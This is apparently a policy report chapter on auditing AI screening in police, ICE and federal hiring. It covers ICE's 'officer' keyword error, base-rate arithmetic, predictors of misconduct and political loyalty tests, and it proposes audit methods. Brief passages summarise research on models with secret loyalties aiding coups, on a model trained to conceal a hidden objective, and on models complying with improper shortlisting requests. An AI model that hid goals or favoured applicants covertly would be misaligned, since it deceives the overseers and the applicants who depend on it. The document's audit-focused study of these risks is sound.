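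A narrow audit can mislead people who take it as proof that a tool is fair overall, and several vendors have encouraged that mistake. The law also relies on employers to admit that it covers them, and those who do can be sued. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer describes its use. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they deploy a tool, and would have the agency keep every audit in one public place.

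Those changes would fix the worst failures and keep the simple calculation. A public employer could adopt most of them voluntarily. For each job, it could publish how many applicants from each group entered the model's screen and how many passed at the cut-off it actually used, along with the number who didn't state their race or sex. For jobs with few applicants, combining figures from several rounds of hiring would also protect people's privacy.

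## Screening errors in police and immigration-enforcement hiring

Most hiring audits look for harm to applicants. In police and immigration-enforcement hiring, a screening error can also harm the public, because officers carry weapons and detain people. If a county's model passes a poor budget analyst, a manager will probably notice the mistakes, and the county will bear the consequences. People stopped by an unfit officer can't choose a different police force, and the department may not learn that the officer is unfit until someone is injured.

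Federal civil-rights law gives agencies little financial reason to hire carefully. In *Board of County Commissioners of Bryan County v. Brown* (1997), an Oklahoma sheriff had hired a relative whose record included assault and battery, and the deputy pulled a passenger from a car and badly injured her knees. The Supreme Court held that the county wasn't liable for the hiring decision, because a victim must show that the injury was a plainly obvious consequence of hiring that person. The same standard would probably protect a county that hired a deputy on a model's mistaken recommendation. People hurt by federal officers have even fewer options. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court refused to let an innkeeper bring a constitutional claim for damages against a Border Patrol agent for excessive force.

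### The résumé error at ICE

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people whom the government says are in the United States unlawfully. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion. According to YAC News' *ICE cut deportation officer training by up to 45 per cent* (2026), ICE set aside more than $8 billion of that money to hire and train up to 10,000 deportation officers. It hired 7,405 over the next year, compared with 438 in all of fiscal 2024. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error* reports that ICE was supposed to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025 and offered signing bonuses of $50,000.

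In January 2026, NBC News reported, citing two unnamed officials, that an AI tool had sent some ICE recruits to the wrong training course. According to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, ICE used the tool to scan résumés for recruits with law enforcement experience, who took a four-week online course. Everyone else was supposed to spend eight weeks at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center in Georgia, studying immigration law and firearms handling.

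The officials said the tool selected anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer". Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained* gives the example of a compliance officer, whose job is usually to check that a company follows regulations. The tool also accepted people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. According to the officials, it classified most new applicants as experienced.

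ICE discovered the mistake in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring drive. Staff began reading résumés by hand and recalled the affected recruits for the full course. The officials didn't know how many people had received the wrong training or how many of those had started making arrests. They thought most had probably received some further training at their field offices, which train new officers before sending them out.

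The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, confirmed an error but described a smaller one. A spokesperson told the Daily Beast that it affected about 200 of 12,000 hires, that all 200 went on to full training, and that nobody began enforcement duties without the right preparation. This doesn't flatly contradict the officials, since a recruit can report to a field office without making arrests. The spokesperson added that "two-thirds of the applicants were not hired". The statement is ambiguous, but if it refers to the applicants the tool misclassified, there were about 600 of them.

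DHS also said it expected more than 85% of new hires to be experienced officers. The share appears to be lower among deportation officers. According to inspector general figures reported by YAC News, 5,875 had graduated by June 2026, and 3,516 of them (about 60%) had taken the online course for experienced recruits. The two percentages cover different groups, because the 12,000 hires include other kinds of officers and agents.

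The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026) lists the kind of AI used for screening as unknown. The reported behaviour looks more like that of a keyword filter than an LLM, since a capable LLM can usually tell a compliance officer from a police officer. But a badly written instruction could make an LLM behave the same way.

### What the government has published since

DHS's AI inventory lists a résumé screener at ICE, the high-impact tool that the agency retired by July 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) adds that the screener used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates. FedScoop could not establish whether this was the tool that failed. The dates suggest that it wasn't, because the error happened in autumn 2025 and the inventory lists the screener as in use from January 2026.

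The January inventory also listed the screener's pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review as unfinished. This didn't necessarily violate the federal requirements, which ICE had until April to meet. But ICE started scoring applicants with an LLM before it had finished testing the system, a few months after a résumé tool had gone wrong. If that earlier tool was not the screener listed, the inventory may omit it. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) notes that DHS's inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting.

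On 2 December 2026, the inspector general published an audit of ICE's training. The reported findings concern the courses, not the AI tool, but they make the sorting error look more serious. The online course had replaced 29 days of in-person training. According to MPR News' *Trump’s ICE hiring surge came with steep cuts to officer training* (2026), most recruits finished it in under ten days and five finished in under two hours. They could retake the exams as often as they liked, and one needed 32 attempts. A compliance officer sent to this course by mistake could therefore have missed far more training than the difference between eight weeks and four suggests.

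Recruits whom ICE sorted correctly also got less training than earlier classes. ABC News' *ICE loosened training standards for thousands of officers, internal watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the academy course for people without police experience shrank from 543 hours to 297.5. The inspector general found no evidence that ICE had analysed the effects of the cuts beforehand. ICE accepted the recommendations, restored a 72-day course for classes starting from July 2026, and said graduates of the shorter course would get further training.

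Training is normally a second safeguard, because instructors can fail a recruit whom screening should have rejected. ICE weakened that safeguard while hiring faster and sorting recruits with a faulty tool. An auditor assessing a screening model for police work needs to know what happens to recruits after screening, because the same error rate is more dangerous when the next stage catches fewer mistakes.

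### Why most of the people flagged can be wrong

A screening tool can flag nearly every applicant with law enforcement experience and still produce a list made up mostly of people without it. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1,000 have worked in law enforcement. The tool flags 950 of those 1,000 (95%), but it also flags 1,800 of the other 9,000 (20%). About 65% of the 2,750 people on its list have no law enforcement experience.

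In general, if $b$ is the share of applicants who have the experience, $t$ the share of them that the tool flags, and $f$ the share of everyone else that it flags, then

$$\text{share of flagged applicants who lack it} = \frac{(1-b)f}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

The table keeps the tool the same and changes only the applicants.

| Experienced applicants out of 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of the list that is wrong |
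|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,800 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 8,500 | 8,075 | 300 | 4% |

These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for ICE, but they show why a vendor's accuracy figure from one employer may not hold for another. A recruitment drive with large bonuses and national advertising will attract many people from outside policing, which brings an agency's applicant pool closer to the first row. In that row the tool still classifies 81.5% of all applicants correctly, because it leaves 7,200 inexperienced people off the list, so the problem would not show up in an overall accuracy figure.

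### The test that would have caught it

The simplest check is to read some of the flagged résumés before acting on them. If 65% of the flags are wrong, a random sample of five flagged résumés has a more than 99% chance of including at least one mistake. If DHS is right that the error affected only 200 of 12,000 hires, a random sample of 180 new hires would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 200. Two people could read 180 résumés in a day or two.

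Before launch, an agency should also test the tool on applications written to confuse it. These should include applications from a loan officer, an army officer with no policing duties, a mall security officer, and a teacher who writes "I want to become an officer". They should also include applications from a deputy sheriff and a state trooper whose résumés never use the word "officer". The test's writers need to decide beforehand which roles count, since a prison guard or a military police reservist might qualify under one definition and not another.

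Most of the audits that lawmakers require would have missed this error. A New York bias audit doesn't check whether a tool classifies applicants correctly, and the impact ratios might have looked normal because the tool misclassified people of every group. A reliability test would have found nothing because a keyword rule gives the same answer every time. Changing an applicant's name from Greg to Emily wouldn't have exposed the error either, since the word "officer" would still have been in the résumé.

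Once an agency has a list, it can ask each person for a police certificate or call the last department they worked for. At 15 minutes each, checking all 2,750 people in the example would take one person about 690 hours, or 17 working weeks. This is a small expense in a hiring drive with an $8 billion budget, and an agency already needs to find out why each officer left.

### What predicts misconduct

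Even a tool that recognised police experience perfectly would have listed officers fired for misconduct. Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport studied such officers in *The Wandering Officer* (2020), using records of all 98,000 full-time officers who worked for almost 500 Florida agencies over thirty years. In an average year, just under 1,100 serving officers, about 3% of the state's total, had previously lost a police job this way. They were more likely to be fired from their next job, and to receive a complaint for what Florida calls a "moral character violation", than new recruits or experienced officers with no dismissal on record.

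Grunwald and Rappaport couldn't determine the exact reasons for the firings, and a new employer may watch a previously fired officer more closely. The pattern is still strong enough to justify finding out about every past dismissal before making a job offer. Officers fired from their most recent job tended to move to smaller agencies with fewer resources, which also have the fewest staff to check an AI tool's work.

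In *Bad Cops* (2009), Robert Kane and Michael White compared 1,543 officers whom the New York City Police Department forced out for misconduct between 1975 and 1996 with their police academy classmates. The officers forced out were more likely to have had a criminal record or a poor employment history before they joined. A background investigator can find this information, which résumés usually omit.

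They also found that the department was more likely to have forced out Black officers. This disparity could partly reflect how the department disciplined officers, and a model trained to predict dismissals would learn those disciplinary habits along with any real signs of risk. An agency that wants to predict misconduct should define it by specific, proven acts where it can. This won't remove the problem completely, because investigators decide whose conduct to examine.

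Past complaints are also informative about officers who transfer from another department. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (2019), by Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach, found that the 1% of Chicago officers with the worst records of civilian allegations generated almost five times the number of payouts in civil-rights lawsuits. This evidence helps only with experienced applicants, whom ICE trained least, because new recruits have no such record.

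Psychological screening adds some information. In *Identifying MMPI-2 Predictors of Police Officer Integrity and Misconduct* (2007), Martin Sellbom, Gary Fischler and Yossef Ben-Porath followed 291 male officers who had taken the MMPI-2, a long true-or-false personality questionnaire. Several of its scales predicted later misconduct, and the most useful cut-offs were lower than those clinicians normally use to identify a disorder. The sample is small, and because it includes only people who were hired, it can't show how rejected applicants would have behaved.

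Evidence for the MMPI-2 doesn't support asking an LLM to judge an applicant's character from a cover letter. An LLM's impression of someone's temperament lacks the test's fixed questions and decades of data. US disability law also generally forbids medical examinations before a conditional job offer, and courts have treated the MMPI as a medical examination. An agency that told an LLM to look for signs of mental illness in applications could break that rule at the first stage of hiring.

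Serious misconduct is also rare, so even a useful predictor will mostly flag people who would never commit it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recruits would eventually commit career-ending misconduct. A test that identifies 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 12 of the 20 and 98 others, so about 89% of the people it flagged would have been acceptable officers. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate someone further, but a poor reason to reject them automatically.

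### Background checks, with and without AI

Some checks also came too late in the ICE hiring drive. In a whistleblower complaint, an ICE unit chief who directly oversaw more than 100 employees evaluating applicants said that people had received job offers before passing basic fingerprint, identity or credit checks (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Trump's Push to Hire 12,000 ICE Officers 'Weakened Readiness'* (Hanson, 2026) summarises an April review of public records on more than 40 recently hired officers. The review found that some had started work before their background checks were finished, and some had debts, court cases or troubled work histories.

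That review covered too few officers to estimate a rate for the whole agency. The department has better figures. In December 2025, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) asked federal auditors to find out how many recruits ICE had removed from training, and how many from field work, because of adverse findings. The second number matters more for public safety because those recruits had already been working as officers.

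Senator Dick Durbin has warned that ICE's hiring surge will probably increase misconduct, according to The Star's *ICE struggles to vet recruits amid US immigration enforcement push* (2026). He compared it with the Border Patrol's recruitment drive in the 2000s, after which allegations against its agents increased. The comparison is plausible but weak evidence, because a larger force will attract more allegations even if its agents behave no worse. A fair test would compare allegations per agent for people hired before and during a hiring push.

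Vendors now offer AI to speed up these checks. NEOGOV's tool summarises background files, and other companies use AI to search applicants' social-media posts for threats or bigotry. An LLM could do some of this work well, such as comparing the jobs an applicant lists with those in a credit report and flagging a missing employer. But a summary may omit something important, such as a dismissal, and an investigator who reads only the summary won't know about it. This could happen even though the tool would probably not count as the principal basis for hiring that person.

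There seems to be no widely known independent test of these products on police files. A department could run one using closed investigations in which its own staff have already found the important facts. It would remove the investigators' conclusions, give the tool the remaining documents, and count how many of those facts the tool reported. If the tool found 90 of 100, its true rate would probably be between 83% and 94%. The department should report results separately for past dismissals, violence and dishonesty, because a tool that finds every unpaid bill but misses one dismissal in five could still have a good average.

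Social-media searches need a separate test for false alarms. A model may mistake a quoted slur, a joke or a song lyric for the applicant's own opinion, and it may confuse two people with the same name. The search can also reveal an applicant's politics or religion, which a public employer generally may not use against them. It can't replace a call to a police chief the applicant used to work for.

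An automated search can't find misconduct that is missing from the databases it searches. The National Decertification Index, run by an association of state police-standards agencies, lists officers who have lost their licences, but a department can fire an officer without the state revoking the officer's licence. The Justice Department closed a separate federal database of officer misconduct in early 2025, after President Trump revoked the executive order that required it. An agency that relies on automated searches should therefore contact every previous police employer and ask to see the applicant's personnel file.

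### Weighing a wrongful hire against a wrongful rejection

An ordinary accuracy score counts every mistake equally, but for a job that involves force, an agency will usually consider it worse to hire someone dangerous than to reject someone suitable. Suppose a police department is choosing between two screens for 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom are unsuitable. The last column counts each wrongful hire as ten wrongful rejections.

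| | Unsuitable people passed | Suitable people rejected | Total errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screen | 10 | 95 | 105 | 195 |
| Lenient screen | 25 | 19 | 44 | 269 |

The lenient screen makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the strict one, but the strict screen does better if the department counts a wrongful hire as worse than about five wrongful rejections. The department can't derive that weight from statistics, and it should choose the weight publicly before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever weight favours the tool it has already bought.

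The same weights imply a cut-off for individual applicants. If $p$ is the chance that an applicant is unsuitable, $H$ the cost of a wrongful hire and $R$ the cost of a wrongful rejection, rejecting the applicant has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{R}{H + R}$$

With a ratio of ten to one, the cut-off is about a 9% chance of being unsuitable. An applicant just above it still has roughly a 91% chance of being suitable, so rejection would be hard to justify when a department can find out more. A fuller investigation takes some staff time, but it can reduce both kinds of error. In the example, the strict screen would send 135 people for further investigation, 40 of them unsuitable. The calculation also depends on accurate risk estimates, which a department can't assume from a model that nobody has checked against officers' later conduct.

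Even when the stakes are high, a screen shouldn't reject people for irrelevant reasons. A verbal test like the one in *Washington v. Davis* could fail many more Black applicants than white ones without keeping any violent people off the force. Rejecting good candidates can also harm the public if the department hires worse ones instead. An audit of a police screen should therefore report how often the screen wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts applicants in each group, and list the reason for every rejection so that someone can check whether it is relevant to the job.

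Specialists can measure wrongful rejections by investigating a random sample of applicants the model rejected. Wrongful hires take longer to find because the agency has to follow each class of recruits through training and the first years of service, recording proven complaints, dismissals, and resignations during an investigation. It should count these resignations because an officer who leaves before a hearing may otherwise have a clean record when applying to another agency.

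## Political tests and hidden criteria in government hiring

A hidden criterion is a consideration that affects who passes but appears in neither the job announcement nor the scoring guide. A police department can say openly that it rejects applicants with a record of violence, but an official could also use a screening model to reject people for a reason nobody would announce, such as their politics.

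Screening applicants for political loyalty used to require the cooperation of many people, some of whom objected. In 2002 a Justice Department committee reviewed young lawyers applying for career posts. According to a 2008 report by the department's inspector general and its Office of Professional Responsibility, the committee rejected 80% of candidates with liberal affiliations and 9% of those with conservative ones. Political screening returned in 2006, when one official searched the internet for applicants' views. Career staff noticed that strong candidates had disappeared from the list, and a group of employees wrote anonymously to Congress.

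Screening applicants for loyalty takes far fewer people with an LLM. Reading the essays and résumés of 100,000 applicants at five minutes each would take one person about four years. At a dollar per million tokens (word fragments), an LLM could read the same files for a few hundred dollars. The instruction to look for loyalty might be one sentence in a prompt that two or three people have seen.

A model can infer an applicant's politics without party membership records, using hints in past employers, volunteer work, essays and public posts. Petter Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages with Zero-Shot Learning*, found that GPT-4 identified American politicians' parties from single messages more accurately than human readers did. The politics of someone applying to be an accountant are harder to identify, but even inaccurate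 screening can change who gets hired.

Suppose half of all applicants support the governing party and a model guesses each person's side correctly 85% of the time. A hidden instruction adds half a standard deviation to the scores of presumed supporters. If the agency interviews the top tenth, about 65% of interviewees will be supporters. Party support in the United States differs by race and sex, so an ordinary bias audit might detect part of this effect, but the auditor would probably look for another cause.

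Loyalty matters most in police forces, prisons and the armed forces, because officers who refuse to make unlawful arrests can stop a government from abusing its power. A tax clerk who dislikes an order has less influence and can delay some paperwork.

### What the law forbids

The first of the Supreme Court's main decisions on patronage, the practice of giving public jobs to political supporters, was *Elrod v. Burns* (1976). A newly elected Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, had dismissed Republican employees, including a guard at the juvenile court, and threatened to dismiss a process server. The Court held that dismissing such employees for their party allegiance violates the First Amendment. It made an exception for policy-making posts, because voters who elect a new government expect it to be able to change policy.

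In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), a new public defender in New York State wanted to replace two assistants because they were Republicans. The Supreme Court ruled that, whatever a job is labeled, the hiring authority must show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing it effectively. Affiliation wasn't an appropriate requirement for assistant public defenders because they owe their loyalty to clients.

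*Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the rule to hiring, promotion and transfer. The governor's personnel office controlled hiring for about 60,000 state posts and allegedly considered whether applicants had voted in Republican primaries or given the party money. One plaintiff said the state had repeatedly refused to hire him as a prison guard because he lacked the support of party officials. Four justices dissented. Justice Scalia argued that patronage was a long American tradition that strengthened political parties, and that judges should leave the choice to legislatures.

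The exception is less settled for police than these cases suggest. In *Jenkins v. Medford* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed North Carolina sheriffs to dismiss deputies for political disloyalty, reasoning that deputies act on the sheriff's behalf. The same court narrowed that ruling in *Bland v. Roberts* (2013), which protected deputies who worked mainly as jailers. One of them had "liked" the Facebook campaign page of the sheriff's opponent, which the court held was protected speech. Courts elsewhere have ruled differently, so how freely a county may consider a deputy's politics depends partly on where it is.

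Federal statutes are stricter for career jobs. The merit system principles require agencies to select people solely on relative ability, knowledge and skills, and to treat applicants fairly regardless of political affiliation. Political discrimination is also a prohibited personnel practice, which the Office of Special Counsel can investigate. A civil-service rule, 5 CFR 4.2, forbids officials with hiring authority from inquiring about the political affiliation or religious beliefs of applicants for competitive-service jobs. Telling an LLM to infer an applicant's party seems to be such an inquiry, even if no official asks the applicant.

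### The federal essay questions

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a hiring plan to recruit people "dedicated to the furtherance of American ideals, values, and interests". The Office of Personnel Management issued the plan in May. It added four short essay questions to applications for most career jobs at or above grade GS-5, roughly the entry grade for college graduates.

The third question asked how applicants would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities in this role". Applicants were to name one or two orders or initiatives "that are significant to you" and explain how they would help carry them out. Some other questions covered topics such as work ethic and efficiency, according to Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025).

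Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* (2025) reports that OPM softened the plan the next month, after critics called it a loyalty test. OPM told agencies that the answers were optional, that nobody would score or rate them, and that they must not serve as an "ideological litmus test". Hiring managers and agency leaders were to treat the answers like a cover letter. Applicants had up to 200 words for each answer and had to certify that they hadn't used an LLM to write it.

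Essay answers can decide an appointment even if nobody scores them. In February 2026, OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) told agencies that their leaders, including political appointees, or those leaders' designees should review a package containing the essay answers and must approve the selection before any tentative offer. The guidance also recommended a final "executive interview" to confirm "alignment with agency values", while requiring every decision to rest strictly on merit. A manager can't easily show whether a candidate was rejected on merit or for a perceived lack of alignment.

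Three unions sued in November 2025. By then the question had appeared on more than 5,800 job postings, including ones for a meat cutter and a laundry worker. Such jobs usually fall under the separate Wage Grade pay system, which OPM had exempted, so some agencies may have used the question more widely than OPM intended. Government Executive (2026) reported that the unions later told the court that applicants couldn't skip the question on USAJOBS. In June 2026 the unions asked an appeals court to order the trial judge to rule promptly.

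On 11 September, Judge George O'Toole suspended the "loyalty" question while the case continues. He found that the unions would probably succeed in showing that the government has "no legitimate governmental interest" in the political beliefs of applicants for civil service jobs. *US judge blocks Trump administration’s ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants* (Raymond, 2026) reports that more than 70,000 postings had carried the question by the time of the ruling, according to the unions' lawyers. The jobs ranged from crane operator to armed nuclear materials courier.

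O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to Wagner's *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (2026). AFGE (2026), the largest federal employees' union and one of the plaintiffs, says OPM told agencies a week later not to consider those answers. OPM also introduced a new question, which Wagner describes in *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers* (2026) as less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions. That ability is closer to a job requirement, though an agency that hires armed officers should also want people who would refuse an unlawful instruction.

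The September ruling is preliminary, and there appears to be no final judgment yet. It doesn't establish that anyone lost a job over an answer. O'Toole wrote that the case "is about speech, not about employment actions" (quoted in Gruenberg, 2026, *Judge stays Trump regime’s ‘loyalty question’ for federal job applicants*).

No public evidence shows that an agency has used an LLM to score these essays. OPM's 2025 guidance forbids scoring them by any means, but neither it nor the February document tells agencies to exclude them from software that summarises or compares applications. A model that receives the whole application package will process the essays unless someone removes them.

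### Accountability or a loyalty test

The government defends the questions first on grounds of democratic accountability. Voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and career staff who quietly obstruct it make those votes count for less. An OPM official told Axios that the president has "the power of superintendence over the Executive Branch" and clear legal authority to ask the questions. Kupor has stressed that answering is optional and that agencies can't consider political beliefs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*. On this view, an essay about presidential priorities shows whether an applicant understands the job and wants to do it.

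Protect Democracy, one of the groups representing the unions, sets out their reply in *“Loyalty hiring” is politicizing the civil service. It’s illegal* (2025). It argues that the question makes a job conditional on professed loyalty, lets officials favour people who share their views, and pressures applicants into praising policies they may oppose, while others will stay silent or never apply. The loss of potential applicants is the hardest effect to measure, because agencies have no record of them, and it would occur even if every official ignored the answers. The unions also argue that collecting the answers breaches the Privacy Act, which restricts federal records of how people exercise First Amendment rights.

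Max Stier, who heads the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, objected in a story carried by TribLive that a dental hygienist at a veterans' hospital doesn't need to understand the president's executive orders.

The accountability argument justifies asking some applicants whether they would carry out lawful policies they dislike. For example, a manager hiring a benefits officer could describe a new eligibility rule and ask how the applicant would apply it. The 2025 question went further by asking which of the president's policies mattered to the applicant personally. Applicants who would faithfully apply all of those policies but admired none could not answer it honestly.

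### Do models favour applicants by politics or religion?

A model might favour applicants from one political side even if nobody tells it to. Far fewer experiments have tested for this than for race or gender bias. Veldanda and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, had GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude match résumés to job categories and summarise them. The models were largely consistent when the researchers changed race or gender, but their results changed when the résumé showed a political affiliation or a pregnancy. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the study is a reason to test current models but a poor guide to how they behave.

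The evidence on religion is also old. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), Abid, Farooqi and Zou had GPT-3 continue a sentence about two Muslims walking into a building. It produced violent text in 66 of 100 attempts, far more often than for other religions. The experiment shows that a model can learn a hostile association from its training text, but it did not test how GPT-3 evaluates job applicants.

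Human reviewers are a low standard to compare a model against. In *Fear and Loathing Across Party Lines* (2015), Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked Americans to choose between two students for a scholarship. About 80% of party supporters picked the student from their own party. For *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks* (2020), Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong sent applications to more than 4,000 American employers and revealed the applicants' religion only on their social-media profiles. Callback rates didn't differ reliably overall, but in the most Republican states they were about 17% for the Christian candidate and 2% for the Muslim one. A neutral model could therefore be fairer than the officials it assists.

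That possibility disappears if an official instructs the model to prefer one side. The model might refuse, but an agency shouldn't rely on that. Roy and colleagues found that models given no rules on who could make exceptions complied with 65% of improper requests to shortlist someone. An official could also avoid political words and ask for "commitment to the mission".

### Loyal staff, or no staff

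In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a check on illegal power. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize or keep power illegally has needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

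Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help people carry out a coup. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt. Or a few people could gain sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The researchers therefore want developers and governments to prohibit AI from helping with coups, audit systems for secret loyalties, and spread access to powerful systems among several institutions.

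Their main concern is that AI will replace people who might refuse orders. Screening recruits for loyalty would partly achieve the same effect, and could be done sooner because it keeps the human force and changes who joins it.

However, it would usually be slow. Suppose half the officers in a force of 10,000 support the governing party. If the force replaces 6% of its staff each year and 65% of recruits are supporters, supporters will make up only about 53% after four years. If the force instead doubled in a single recruitment drive, their share would rise to 57.5% at once. The risk is therefore greater during rapid expansion, and ICE's recent growth shows that an agency can take on thousands of officers in a year.

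There are good reasons to doubt that an LLM screen alone could make a coup possible. Voting for a leader is different from being willing to break the law for one, and an essay can't reliably distinguish the two. Ambitious applicants will write whatever they think the reader wants. Rulers have also filled armies and secret police with loyalists for centuries without computers. The screen still deserves attention because a force doesn't need to be uniformly loyal to be dangerous. A commander could use the same scores to choose a small unit for a particular task.

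Software could also make political screening easier to expose, because an LLM needs a written instruction to apply a loyalty test that a hiring committee could agree on in conversation. Investigators can read that instruction only if whoever controls the records keeps it.

### Finding a hidden criterion

The auditor first needs the exact text that reached the model, including any instructions the vendor added, along with the model version and any examples used to adapt it. Before the job opens, the agency could deposit a digital fingerprint of the prompt with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. It doesn't reveal the prompt, but an auditor can use it later to confirm that the agency has handed over the original.

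The auditor can adapt the name-swap method to political signals. One version of a résumé might list the applicant as treasurer of the College Republicans, another of the College Democrats, and a third of a chess club. Comparing the first two with the chess club version shows whether the model rewards one party or penalises any political activity. The auditor can also swap religious congregations, past employers, and essays that praise different presidents' policies.

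These tests need few applications if the hidden preference is large. If the score difference between two versions of an application has a standard deviation of 4 points, about ten pairs are enough to reliably detect a 5-point bonus, though detecting a small bonus takes many more. The main obstacle is getting access to the system the agency actually uses.

The auditor should then compare the stated criteria with the actual ones by rescoring real applications under the published instructions. Let $\bar{y}$ be a group's average score in the agency's logs and $\bar{x}$ its average when the auditor rescores the same files. With subscript 1 for applicants whose files suggest support for the governing party and 0 for everyone else,

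$$\text{hidden effect} = (\bar{y}_1 - \bar{x}_1) - (\bar{y}_0 - \bar{x}_0)$$

If supporters averaged 74 in the logs and 70 on rescoring, while the others averaged 69 both times, something outside the published instructions raised supporters' scores by about 4 points. This method fails if the original model version is no longer available. It also misses any preference that comes from the published instructions or the model itself, because that preference would affect both sets of scores. The auditor therefore needs the swaps as well.

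A developer could train a model to hide its preference. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. An auditor with only a vendor's test account is in much the same position. Submitting some test applications unannounced through the ordinary application site would at least make it harder for the agency or the software to treat them differently from real ones.

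Political preference can also enter after the model has finished screening applicants. The Justice Department's investigators found such preference in 2008 by classifying applicants' affiliations and comparing rejection rates. An auditor could do the same for the leadership review that precedes a federal job offer. The auditor should keep the classifications from the agency, whose hiring officials aren't allowed to ask for that information.

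An audit for hidden political criteria does not work if the official who makes the appointments also chooses the auditor, pays for the audit or can stop it. An inspector general is independent of an agency's personnel office but not of the president, who can remove inspectors general and dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. He dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel the next month. If the suspected loyalty test comes from the top of the government, the auditor should answer to a legislature or a court.

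### Access to police and security agencies

Most armed public employees in the United States work for state and local police forces, sheriffs and prisons, or for the military. State secrets seldom prevent an audit of a model that screens police or prison applicants. A state auditor, civil service commission or police standards board could inspect the model's prompts if state law gave it the power, and the agency's contract could require the vendor to cooperate. Exam security is a fair reason to withhold current test questions from the public, but an auditor can see them in confidence.

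Federal security agencies are harder to examine. The statute on prohibited personnel practices excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies, so applicants they reject generally can't use the usual complaint process. The heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments can stop some inspector general inquiries to protect national security, though they must explain their reasons to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, has limited power to demand intelligence records.

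OMB's AI safeguards also exempt national security systems. The legal definition of these systems generally excludes routine personnel software, so an agency would have trouble claiming the exemption for an ordinary résumé screener unless the screener itself was classified.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the CIA's screening methods could help foreign intelligence services avoid detection, and publishing a list of applicants could endanger people who later work undercover. But people with security clearances could still inspect the screening. The congressional intelligence committees could send cleared technical staff to run the swaps on the agency's own computers, and a judge could review the prompts in private. Canada has a standing body for this kind of work, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can see almost all classified material except cabinet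 confidences.

The reviewer could then publish the number of test applications, the average effect of each political signal, and whether the logged prompt matched the one deposited beforehand. These figures would not identify any applicant or reveal to a foreign intelligence service how to pass the screen.
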